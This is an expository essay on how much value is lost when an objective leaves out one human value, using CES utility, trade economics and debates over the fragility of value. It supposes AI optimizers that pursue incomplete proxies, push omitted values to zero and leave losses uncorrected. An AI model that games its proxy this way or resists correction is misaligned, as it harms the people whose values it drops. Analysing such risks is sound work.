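# Substitutes or complements: how much is lost when one human value is left out

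## What it means to leave out a value

People care about many things at once, but the objectives they give to institutions and machines usually cover only some of them. Governments measure education by test scores and welfare by GDP, and people who want to be healthy count their steps. The philosopher Neth gives these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and grants that such substitutes are useful, since the real thing is often too complicated to measure. Writers disagree about how much is lost when an objective leaves out one value. Some hold that the loss is roughly the share that value had, others that it can be nearly everything. Much of the disagreement is about human preferences, specifically whether more of one good can make up for less of another, and what things are like when a good is missing entirely.

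Suppose the residents of a small town care about health, learning and friendship. The council has 12 units of money, and each unit buys one unit of health (through clinic hours), learning (through teaching) or friendship (through the upkeep of the halls and clubs where people meet). An even split gives 4 of each. The council then hands the budget to an optimizer, which could be software or an official, with the instruction to raise health and learning as far as possible and to treat the two alike. The instruction does not mention friendship. Money spent on halls and clubs could go to clinics and teaching instead, so the optimizer moves it, and the town ends up with 6 units of health, 6 of learning and 0 of friendship.

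Each of the three goods is an *attribute*, a feature of the world that people care about and that can be higher or lower. The instruction is a *proxy*, the objective that the optimizer pursues as a stand-in for what the residents value. Friendship is an *omitted attribute* because it counts in the residents' true utility (a number that is higher for outcomes that are better for them) but not in the proxy. An attribute's *floor* is the lowest level it can reach, which here is zero.

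*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains an online version of the town. The designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. An even split among all four gives 5 of each and a total of 20. If the floors are at zero and the system spends everything on the two attributes in the proxy, each of them rises to about 7.1 and the total drops to about 14.1.

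Leaving an attribute out differs from giving it the wrong weight, though the result can look the same. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that has learned to care about both the number of meals served and the satisfaction of customers. Some objectives that rise with both goods are still highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The same could happen in the town if the proxy added 2 points for each unit of health or learning and 1 point for each unit of friendship. The halls would then be as empty as if the proxy had left friendship out.

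The *marginal rate of substitution* is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another, given what they have now. *Diminishing returns* means that each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before. A tenth clinic, for example, adds less than the first.

### Three utility functions for one town

Whether the town has suffered a disaster depends on how the three attributes combine. Here are three candidates for the residents' true utility, with health, learning and friendship in that order.

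| Town | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 12 | 30.25 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, leaving out friendship loses nothing, because residents would always accept a unit of health or learning in place of a unit of friendship. The optimizer has made four such swaps, two for each. This result depends on the weights. If a unit of friendship counted double, the best budget would put all 12 units there and score 24, twice the score of the town without friendship. Under the product, the last row scores zero, and residents would trade away more health for friendship as friendship becomes scarcer. At 5.5, 5.5, 1, a resident would give up health at a rate of 5.5 to 1 for a little more friendship. Under the minimum, which economists call Leontief utility, only the scarcest good counts, so the extra health and learning add nothing once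 friendship falls behind. All three are special or limiting cases of one family, CES utility.

It is tempting to conclude that additive utility is the forgiving kind and multiplicative utility the harsh kind. That would be a mistake. Utility is additive when it is a sum of separate contributions, one from each attribute, and nothing requires those contributions to be straight lines. Let each one be a logarithm:

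U = ln(health) + ln(learning) + ln(friendship)

With a budget of 12 units, the even split scores 4.16 on the sum of logarithms. If friendship shrinks and health and learning share the rest equally, the score is 3.41 at 1 unit of friendship, 1.26 at a tenth of a unit, −1.02 at a hundredth and −10.2 at a millionth, and it falls without limit as friendship approaches zero. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the sum and the product rank every town with some of each good in the same order, even though only the sum is additive.

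A sum of square roots is also additive and curved, but it behaves quite differently. The even split scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The town without friendship scores about 4.9, so its residents are worse off but not ruined.

### Compensation, curvature and the floor

Arguments about omitted values often conflate three questions: whether other goods can compensate, how fast returns diminish, and how bad things are at the minimum. We can use the town's numbers to separate them.

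Suppose that friendship is stuck at a low level and the council can raise more money for health and learning to make residents as well off as they were under the even split. With square roots, 9 units each of health and learning are enough even if there is no friendship at all, so the budget must rise from 12 to 18. With the product, it takes 8 units of each when friendship is at 1, and 80 of each when friendship is at a hundredth. If friendship is at zero, no budget is large enough. An *essential attribute* is one whose complete absence no amount of the others can make up for. The minimum is stricter still, because no amount of health or learning helps even when friendship is at 1.

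A value can have diminishing returns without being essential. Square roots and logarithms both have diminishing returns, but only logarithms make friendship essential. Diminishing returns mainly determine how best to divide effort. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can stand on a left square or a right square and does not know which of them earns reward. It assigns a 50.1 percent probability to the left. If every turn is worth the same, the best plan is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong then lets returns shrink very slowly, so that after n turns on a square the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1), and the best plan is now to keep returning to both squares indefinitely. Staying on the left would still lose rather little expected reward by the robot's own probabilities, because returns that shrink so slowly are nearly constant.

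Armstrong also suggests that diminishing returns are part of why people fear single-minded optimization. On this view, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not nearly as good as an ideal one, and a universe without anything like humans in it is a failure, "not just the zero of a linear scale". The first point is about how quickly returns diminish, while the second is about how bad the lowest point is. Returns can diminish considerably without the lowest point being terrible, as they do with the square roots.

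How bad the floor is depends on where it lies as well as on the utility there. Neth works through a case with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, and the feasible combinations are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a good uses twice as much of the available resources as the one before. The best feasible point has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that contains only happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, since beauty cannot go below zero. As Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us." If the floor is instead −10, which could stand for active ugliness, the same proxy takes the total down to about −5.7 while adding less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. Utility is a plain sum in both cases, with no diminishing returns and perfect compensation, so all the damage comes from the depth of the floor.

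A minimum level of the omitted value can also reduce the loss under a harsh function. If neighbours still met a little without any halls, friendship might never drop below a hundredth of a unit, and the logarithmic function would fall to about −1 instead of falling without limit.

### Most of the value, measured from where?

People who worry about omitted values say that most or nearly all of the value is lost when one is left out. That claim needs a zero point and a scale, and utility does not come with either. As Neth notes, decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant gives a new function that represents the same preferences. Similarly, it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

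With square roots, the omission lowered the town's score from 6 to 4.9. The percentage lost depends on the baseline, even though the facts about the town stay the same. The loss is 18 percent measured from a town where nobody has any health, learning or friendship, which scores 0. It is 9 percent measured from a much worse condition, such as a civil war that scores −6, and 55 percent measured from a run-down but bearable town that scores 4. With logarithms, the first of these percentages can't be calculated, because the town with nothing scores minus infinity.

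One solution is to choose the zero explicitly and use gambles to set the scale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An excellent future is then more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the excellent future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. In the town example, residents would compare 6, 6, 0 for certain with a coin toss between the balanced town and no town at all. If they prefer the toss, the 6, 6, 0 town has lost more than half of the value on this scale. This gives "most" a definite meaning, but it requires people to make a judgement they have never had to make. The zero is also still a choice. In one of their models, Cross and colleagues put the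 human's and the agent's values on a common scale where 0 is the worst outcome imaginable, so extinction need not be 0.

Whether the optimizer did harm also depends on the baseline, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about the harm. Neth calls the gap between the best attainable outcome and the proxy's outcome the ideal proxy loss, and the gap between the status quo and the proxy's outcome the actual proxy loss. In the example of happiness and beauty with the floor at zero, the ideal loss is about 2.4 wherever the world starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts with 3 of each good, but −0.25 if it starts with 2 of each, meaning the proxy made things slightly better.

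### The retained share

A measure in resources avoids part of this trouble. The *retained share* is the fraction of the resources that, spent well, would produce an outcome as good as the one with the omission. With square roots, 8 units spread evenly over the three goods score about 4.9, the same score the optimizer reached with 12, so the retained share is 8/12, or 67 percent. Debreu (1951) used a similar idea in *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* to measure the "dead loss" of a badly arranged economy. His coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that could have left everyone as satisfied as they actually were.

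| Utility function | Friendship at 1 | Friendship at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of square roots | 90% | 67% |
| Product, or sum of logarithms | 78% | 0% |
| Minimum | 25% | 0% |

The product and the sum of logarithms are now in the same row of the table because the retained share depends only on which towns the residents rank as equally good, and relabelling the utilities doesn't change that ranking. With one unit of friendship left, the retained shares for the square roots and the product are fairly close, at 90 and 78 percent. Almost all of the difference between them comes from removing the last unit.

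The measure has limits. It depends on how one counts resources. The content feed of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keeps 71 percent of its total utility, yet half of its resource budget, spread evenly, would have done as well. The measure also doesn't show how to value gambles. If residents' attitudes to risk followed the product (also the form of Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model of the value of the future), half the budget spent evenly would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, only an eighth of the full 64. Finally, the measure can't fall below zero, so it gives the same score to an outcome as bad as spending nothing and to one that is far worse.

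How far a town moves along its row, towards zero friendship, depends on how hard the optimizer pushes. A proxy gives the optimizer no reason to protect an attribute it omits, and whenever reducing that attribute frees resources for the others, doing so can raise the proxy score. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes the general point that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables it controls will often push the rest to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this under stated assumptions. The pressure is absent when the omitted attribute uses nothing the others need. If people made their friends in the clinic waiting room, for example, more clinics would bring more friendship. In the town described, an official who cuts the halls' funding by a tenth and splits the money between clinics and schools leaves residents with 4.2, 4.2 and 3.6. Under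 the product, the retained share is 99.7 percent, a loss nobody would notice. An optimizer that keeps cutting until the halls have no money reduces the share to zero.

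## How substitutability sets the size of the loss

A single number, the elasticity of substitution, separates the town's utility functions from one another. Let y be the amount of the omitted attribute and x the amount of everything else people care about. The family they belong to, CES utility (short for constant elasticity of substitution), is

U = [(1−a)x^ρ + a·y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much y counts. The exponent ρ can be any number up to 1. As ρ rises from minus infinity to 1, the elasticity σ rises from zero to infinity.

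σ measures how much people change the mix of goods they buy when relative prices change. Suppose y doubles in price relative to x. People with σ = 2 cut the amount of y they buy per unit of x to a quarter of what it was. With σ = 1 they cut it to a half, so y takes the same share of their money as before. With σ = 0.5 they cut it only to 71 percent and spend a larger share of their money on y, because x is a poor replacement for it.

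The marginal rate of substitution, in units of x per unit of y, works out as

(a/(1−a)) · (x/y)^(1/σ)

Suppose a is 0.1 and people start with one unit of each good. They will trade away x at a rate of one ninth of a unit per unit of y, whatever σ is. But if y falls to a hundredth of a unit, the rate rises to 1.1 when σ is 2, to 11 when σ is 1 and to 1,111 when σ is 0.5.

At ρ = 1 the function is a weighted sum and the goods are perfect substitutes (σ = ∞). At ρ = 1/2 it ranks outcomes the same way as a weighted sum of square roots, so σ = 2 in the town with the square roots. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes x^(1−a)·y^a, or Cobb-Douglas utility. The town's product ranks outcomes the same way as Cobb-Douglas utility with equal weights. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches zero and the function becomes the minimum, or Leontief utility. The weights drop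 out in that limit, so a shortage of even a good with a tiny weight can limit utility.

Economists first used the function to describe production. In "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency" (1961), Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow used it to study how easily capital can replace labour. According to Lau's *Professor Kenneth J. Arrow and the Theory of Production*, economists of the time mostly assumed either fixed proportions or the Cobb-Douglas form, and the 1961 paper showed that real technology fitted neither. Mathematicians already knew the formula as the "mean of order r" from a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, as *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) notes. *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions* (Nerlove, 1967) credits the four economists with popularizing the formula,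 and *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (Biddle, 2020) treats it as a case of multiple discovery.

### The attribute vanishes and nothing replaces it

The starting point is again x = y = 1, where U = 1. Scaling both goods by the same factor scales U by that factor, so a fall in U from 1 to 0.8 is exactly as bad as losing a fifth of each good. U can therefore be read as the share retained.

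Now let y go to zero while x stays where it is. This is the right picture when something destroys the attribute and frees no resources, or when the freed resources go to waste. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so y^ρ shrinks to zero along with y and the second term in the bracket drops out. What remains is

U = (1−a)^(1/ρ) = (1−a)^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so y^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of y. As y shrinks toward zero, that term grows without limit, and so does the bracket. The outer exponent 1/ρ is also negative, so utility falls to zero as the bracket grows. At σ = 1 the function is x^(1−a)·y^a, which is zero whenever y is zero.

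If the missing good has a weight of 0.1, people with perfect substitutes keep 0.90 and lose only that weight. At σ = 2 they keep 0.9², or 0.81. At σ = 1.25 the exponent is 5 and they keep 0.59. The amount they keep continues to fall smoothly, to 0.31 at σ = 1.1 and about 0.00002 at σ = 1.01. The loss can therefore be nearly total even when σ is slightly above 1.

A smaller weight on the missing good reduces the loss only when σ is above 1. At σ = 1.25, people who give that good a weight of 0.01 keep 0.95. At σ = 1 or below, they keep nothing if the weight is above zero, however small it is.

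### The freed resources go to the remaining good

In the town, the halls' money went to clinics and teaching, and an optimizer will generally do something similar with whatever it frees.

Let s be the share of spending that went to y before the omission, when people spent their budget as well as they could. Under CES utility, each good's share of that budget equals its term's share of the sum in the bracket. (At the best budget, prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so spending on x is proportional to (1−a)x^ρ.) Removing y therefore leaves a fraction 1−s of the sum, and the outer exponent turns this into (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) of the original utility. This is the first formula with s in place of a, and s equals a when x = y = 1.

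Next, people spend the freed money on x. Their spending on x was a fraction 1−s of the budget and is now the whole of it, so at unchanged prices x grows by a factor of 1/(1−s). With y gone, U is proportional to x and grows by the same factor:

retained share = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) × 1/(1−s) = (1−s)^(1/(σ−1))

In the earlier town example, friendship had a third of the budget and σ was 2. The formula gives two thirds, which matches the 67 percent found by adding up square roots. The table shows both cases for a good whose weight and former spending share were each 0.1.

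| σ | Nothing replaces the good | Freed resources go to the other good |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |

Reallocation reduces the loss because people spend on x the money they used to spend on y. In every row, this buys them 11 percent more x, which raises the utility left after the omission by 11 percent. For perfect substitutes, this makes up the whole loss. At σ = 1.25, it recovers 7 of the 41 points lost. At σ = 1 or below, there is no utility left to raise, so the extra x does nothing.

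The second formula assumes that freed resources turn into the other good at a constant rate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed, that rate gets steadily worse, so utility falls even though the feed's attributes are perfect substitutes, for which the formula predicts no loss. The formula also assumes that whoever moves the resources spends them sensibly across everything else that matters, so an optimizer with a badly weighted proxy would lose more than the formula predicts.

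### New products and closed borders

Economists have used the second formula since the 1990s to calculate what buyers gain when a new product appears and what they lose when one is withdrawn. They came to it through a problem with price indexes. An index compares what the same goods cost at two dates, but a new product had no price at the first date. The textbook answer is to use its reservation price, the price at which nobody would have bought any. *New Goods and Index Numbers*, an early version of Feenstra's paper on the subject, observed that this price is infinite under CES utility.

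A good can have an infinite reservation price without being essential. For any finite σ, the amount of x that people would give up per unit of y grows without limit as y approaches zero. If y is friendship, they would give up x at an enormous rate for the first tiny amount of it. But because that amount is so small, the total x they would give up for all of their friendship is still finite whenever σ is above 1.

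*New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices* (Feenstra, 1994) shows how to include new varieties in a CES price index without knowing their missing earlier prices. The corrected index is the ordinary index times (λ₁/λ₀)^(1/(σ−1)), where λ₀ and λ₁ are the shares of spending, at the earlier and later dates, on products available at both. If one new product takes a share s of spending and nothing else changes, the correction is (1−s)^(1/(σ−1)), the same expression as the retained share.

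Diewert and Feenstra tabulate how much more money buyers would need to be as well off without a product that accounts for a tenth of all spending. At σ = 2 they would need 11.1 percent more, which is equivalent to a retained share of 0.90. They would need 2.7 percent more at σ = 5 and 1.2 percent more at σ = 10.

Feenstra applied the method to American imports of six manufactured goods. Earlier studies had found that imports rose surprisingly fast as incomes grew, and the corrected price indexes explained only part of this. Feenstra and Shiells (1996), in *Bias in U.S. Import Prices and Demand*, extended the exercise to all American imports. They estimated that the official import price index had been rising 1 to 2 percentage points a year too fast. Correcting for this lowered the estimated rise in imports for each 1 percent rise in income from 2.5 to 1.7 percent. Their figures are rough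 because they used spending by country, as the ideal data on individual firms did not exist.

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012) proved in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* that, in a broad class of trade models, the loss from ending all foreign trade depends on only two numbers, the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods and the response of its imports to trade costs. In the simplest of these models, each country makes its own distinct good, and the loss again follows the retained-share formula, with imports as the omitted good. Imports made up 7 percent of American spending in 2000, and existing estimates of the trade response correspond to a σ between 6 and 11 in that model. From these figures, the paper calculates that the United States would have lost between 0.7 and 1.4 percent of its real income without trade.

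These losses are small mainly because the elasticities are high. If σ for imports had been 2, the same formula would give a loss of 7 percent, and at 1.25 a loss of 25 percent.

Feenstra and Shiells assume from the start that σ is above 1, explaining in a footnote that otherwise every variety would be essential and none could ever be absent from the market. The assumption is sensible for brands and suppliers, because people do get by without any given one. But it means the method could never detect an essential good, so this literature is not evidence that the loss from a missing good is generally small.

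The choice of function also affects the estimate. Diewert and Feenstra studied 19 frozen orange juice products in one shop near Chicago and estimated a σ of 6.6. Using the CES function, they estimated that the arrival of two new products gave shoppers a gain of 0.83 percent. Using a more flexible quadratic function fitted to the same sales, they estimated 0.13 percent. They attribute a factor of about three in this difference to the quadratic function's higher estimates of how strongly shoppers respond to price. The other factor of two comes from the shape of CES demand, which never quite reaches zero however high the price. That shape depends on σ staying constant as purchases fall toward zero.

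### Keeping one percent

So far y has gone to exactly zero. Suppose instead that the optimizer leaves a hundredth or a millionth of y, while x stays at 1 and the weight on y stays at 0.1.

| σ | None left | A millionth left | A hundredth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

If a hundredth of the omitted value remains, the loss is 17 percent at σ = 2, 37 percent at σ = 1 and 91 percent at σ = 0.5. If the freed resources go to x, the loss falls to 8 percent at σ = 2 and 31 percent at σ = 1, but stays at 91 percent at σ = 0.5.

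Whether a trace of an attribute survives matters enormously at σ = 1 but hardly at all at σ = 2. Cobb-Douglas utility, the σ = 1 case, is the standard example of a function under which utility falls to zero when one good is missing, but with this weight y would have to fall to one ten-billionth of its old level before people lost 90 percent. For such people, a proxy that wipes out an attribute completely is a catastrophe, while one that accidentally leaves some of it causes a serious but ordinary loss.

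When σ is below 1, keeping a small amount of y does little to limit the loss. People left with a hundredth of their original y need 21 percent more x to be as well off as before at σ = 2, and 67 percent more at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, no amount of x is enough. With σ = 0.5 and this weight, U is 1/(0.9/x + 0.1/y). Even an unlimited supply of x removes only the first term, so U can never exceed ten times y. With a hundredth of y, U therefore stays below 0.1. People need more than a tenth of their original y before extra x can fully compensate them.

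So "essential" covers two different conditions. At σ = 1, other goods can make up for any shortage except complete absence. Below 1, they can no longer compensate even while some of the good remains, so anyone who wants to protect it has to preserve a substantial amount.

### One friend and all friends

With more than two goods, the plain CES function gives every pair the same σ, so coffee replaces tea exactly as well as it replaces sleep. Economists avoid this with a nested CES function, which combines similar goods into groups using one elasticity and then combines the groups using another.

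Suppose a woman has ten friends and divides her free evenings equally among them. The elasticity σ is 5 between friends, since one is a fairly good substitute for another, and 0.5 between friendship and everything else. Friendship has a weight of 0.1. If one friend moves away and she spends the spare evenings with the other nine, her level of friendship falls to 0.9^(1/4), or 97 percent, of what it was, and her overall utility falls by about 0.3 percent. If nine friends move away and she spends every evening with the tenth, her level of friendship falls to 56 percent of its original level and her utility falls by 7 percent. If the tenth leaves too, her utility falls to zero.

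Anyone who watched a woman lose nine of her ten friends, one at a time, would correctly conclude that friends are easy to replace, but could not predict from this what would happen when she had none.

Trade data show a milder version of the same pattern. *In Search of the Armington Elasticity* (Feenstra, Luck and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers often find buyers switch more readily between foreign suppliers than between foreign and domestic goods. The paper uses a nested CES function to estimate the two elasticities separately. Arkolakis and colleagues also have to replace their simple formula with a more general one when a model has several sectors.

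The nesting can run the other way, with complements inside a group that itself has substitutes. The loss of an irreplaceable part can then be modest. A string quartet that loses its cellist cannot make up for it with a third violin, so σ within the quartet is close to zero and the quartet can no longer play. But the three remaining players may have many other pleasures. If σ between the quartet and those pleasures is 2, and the quartet took a tenth of their time, they keep 90 percent of their enjoyment after they put that time to other uses.

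The size of the loss therefore depends on the level at which the omission happens. A proxy for a good life that leaves out jazz probably leaves out something that other music can largely replace. One that leaves out all music, or every kind of art, drops a whole group, and an elasticity measured between kinds of music is little help in estimating that loss. The high elasticities in the product-variety literature come from comparisons among brands of juice and among foreign suppliers, near the bottom of the nest. For broad goods such as nature or friendship, economists have to estimate σ separately.

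## The view that losing one value can lose almost everything

The *fragility of value* is the thesis that getting one part of human values wrong can lose almost all the value of the future. The most dramatic claims about omitted values concern goods such as novelty and consciousness, which have no market prices from which an economist could estimate σ. The best known of these claims come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He also claimed that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would make the future worthless, though he wrote that this is not true of every dimension.

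Yudkowsky presents this as a conclusion and says that its full defence relies on three quarters of his earlier blog posts. The essay itself argues mainly from three imagined futures. Elsewhere, in a comparison quoted in Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, he says that dialling nine of the ten digits of his telephone number correctly may not connect the caller to someone "who is 90% similar to Eliezer Yudkowsky".

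If the last digit of a telephone number is 5, dialing 4 is no better than dialing 9. No CES utility function behaves like that. Even under Leontief utility, a world with 90 percent of every good is 90 percent as good. The comparison is also stronger than the essay's thesis, since every digit is essential and Yudkowsky holds only that some values are. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* repeats the comparison but concludes only that losing a small part of our values could lead to results most people would now find unacceptable. This is a milder conclusion, because residents might well find a town without friendship unacceptable even if it kept two thirds of its value.

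The same wiki page distinguishes fragility from complexity, the thesis that no short set of rules can summarize what people care about. Values could be complex without being fragile. If value were the sum of a thousand equally weighted goods, describing it would take a long list, but leaving one out would lose at most a thousandth of the total.

### Three futures with one value missing

Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks this one. It spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience throughout all the space it can reach.

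A plain sum of values can also imply that almost everything is lost in this case, though it is natural to read the case as one where variety is an essential attribute that has hit its floor. Suppose the first run of an experience is worth 1 and each repeat is worth half as much as the run before. However often the mind replays the experience, the total never reaches 2. If the mind has time for a million experiences, it could instead have a million different ones, and even if each was only half as good as the best, they would add up to 500,000. No single experience is essential to this sum. The mind goes wrong because its objective lacks diminishing returns, so it treats the millionth replay as if it were worth as much as the first.

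The verdict also depends on a judgement that not everyone shares. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reports that some of his friends would be content with optimal experiences repeated forever, or with a life of bliss inside a simulation. People who think the millionth replay is as good as the first would conclude that the mind Yudkowsky describes has lost nothing.

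In one of the other two futures, a mind cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about whether anything real corresponds to them. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the other future, a mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether this is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

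An ordinary weighted sum could account for either of these futures by giving the missing item nearly all the weight, but it can't account for both. Suppose a future's value is whatever experience contributes plus whatever real achievement contributes, and a future with neither is worth zero. If achievement makes up 90 percent of the total, losing experience removes at most 10 percent. However many terms such a sum has, at most one of them can make up more than half the total. So if losing either experience or achievement would ruin the future, this kind of sum is the wrong form. Either the two are worth far more together than apart (G. E. Moore called such a whole an organic unity), or the absence of one is terrible in itself, as it is when the sum uses logarithms.

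The future without consciousness may show something else again, a missing precondition. The simplest formula for it is

U = C × (the value of everything else)

where C is 1 if anyone is conscious and 0 if nobody is. Joy and love presumably need someone to feel them, so they disappear along with consciousness. One line is missing from the objective, but the world loses dozens of attributes. That makes the example a poor guide to what happens when people lose novelty or friendship, on which fewer other goods depend. A precondition may also be harder to leave out by accident. An objective that really included love between conscious people would preserve consciousness without mentioning it.

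Yudkowsky is also pessimistic because the loss would go uncorrected, which none of these formulas captures. The town's residents could notice that they were lonely and reopen the halls. In the futures he describes, the mind in charge doesn't want the missing thing and nobody else has the power to restore it, so even a moderate loss would last as long as the mind did.

### Whether boredom would appear anyway

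One objection is that any capable mind would need something like boredom. Humans presumably evolved boredom because creatures that try new things find better ones, and a mind that never explored would do badly.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent seeking the highest possible total of something explores only while exploring helps to raise that total. It tries enough options to find a good one, then repeats the best it has found. Given a million days, it might spend a thousand searching and the other 999,000 repeating the best option. In the comments on the LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one reader insists that efficient optimizers do show boredom while most of the options are still unexplored. That behaviour lasts only as long as it is needed, and another reader asks whether calling it boredom isn't like saying that optimizers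 experience hunger whenever they need to eat to live.

Human boredom also depends on a particular sense of what counts as new. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* notes that people don't get bored with the laws of physics, but they are supposed to get bored with one level of a video game, even if its pixels change colour slightly each time. An agent that explores only to raise its score has no reason to count the same things as new.

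Still, the objection has some force. An agent whose objective leaves out novelty may produce some anyway, though perhaps not the kind people care about. In a world that keeps changing or contains rivals, old answers go out of date, so the agent still benefits from searching for new ones. Diminishing returns in the agent's own objective also produce variety, as they did for Armstrong's robot, which kept returning to both squares.

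### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more systematically for a similar conclusion. They start with "common-sense utopia," a future that seems hard to fault. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill then list moral errors that could deprive even this future of much of its value without anyone in it complaining.

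Some of the errors resemble Yudkowsky's examples. People might all live near-identical lives optimized for well-being, even though diversity matters, or they might become "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. Other errors on the list don't involve leaving out an attribute. A society might ban the most valuable goods, treat digital minds as property, stay small when it could fill a galaxy, or weigh suffering wrongly against happiness.

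Even a slightly wrong weight can do enormous damage if it applies for long enough. The version of the essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) gives the example of people who wrongly discount each successive year by 2 percent. They would accept a gain next year in exchange for a loss half as large in every year from 2300 onwards. (The essay starts the losses in 2250, but discounted at 2 percent, those losses would still slightly outweigh the gain.) If the future lasts a million years, the total loss is about 500,000 times the gain.

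Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that, on many moral views, the world is already in a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. This is good evidence that a society can have a serious flaw that many of its members don't recognize. But Moorhouse and MacAskill infer only that, on each of these views, the world has lost a significant fraction of its potential value, which is much less than almost all of it.

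To explain how one flaw could do more damage than that, they suggest that value may come from multiplying relatively independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, as would one of happy, diverse drones because it lacks autonomy. The table shows the arithmetic for ten factors, each from 0 to 1. Its last column assumes each factor rises in proportion to the resources people devote to it.

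| Ten factors | Average | Product | Retained share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 90% |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 72% |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0% |

When the factors are multiplied, ten small shortfalls lose about two thirds of the value, even though none is a disaster on its own, and one bad factor among nine good ones loses 96 percent. The three worlds rank in the same order by retained share, but the first two look far less alarming. Cutting every factor by a tenth loses only a tenth of the resources, but it multiplies the product by 0.9 ten times.

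Whether the alarming figures are right depends on which gambles people would take. Anyone who prefers a world with every factor at 0.9 to a gamble with a 35 percent chance of a perfect world and a 65 percent chance of extinction must value the first world at more than 0.35. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, because it means preferring a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

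They also offer an analogy with individual lives. Someone who has everything except freedom from chronic pain or severe depression might have a level of well-being closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. That is plausible, but a typical life is far from worthless. The analogy also depends on the presence of something bad, so it gives little evidence about how much is lost when a good is missing.

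To show how rare excellent futures would be, Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as the product of five factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03. The best feasible future, which they put at the 99.9th percentile for this model, scores about 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034. Only about 1.6 percent of futures are at least half as good as the best feasible one. If value were the average of the five factors instead, 69 percent of futures would be at least half as good as the best feasible one.

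The factors may not be independent, however. A society wise enough to treat animals well is probably more likely to treat digital minds well. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, 13 percent of futures are at least half as good as the best feasible one, eight times as many as when the factors are independent.

Dependence between values can also make the loss worse. In the town, friendship was low for the same reason that health and learning were high. Independent random draws model a society whose mistakes are unrelated, but an optimizer with an incomplete objective systematically neglects whatever the objective leaves out.

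### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it counts few possible futures as close in value to the best, and *easygoing* if it counts many. Roughly, a view is fussy if the chance of a future at least half as good as the best feasible one is below 1 percent. That chance is conditional on humanity surviving and on people trying no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

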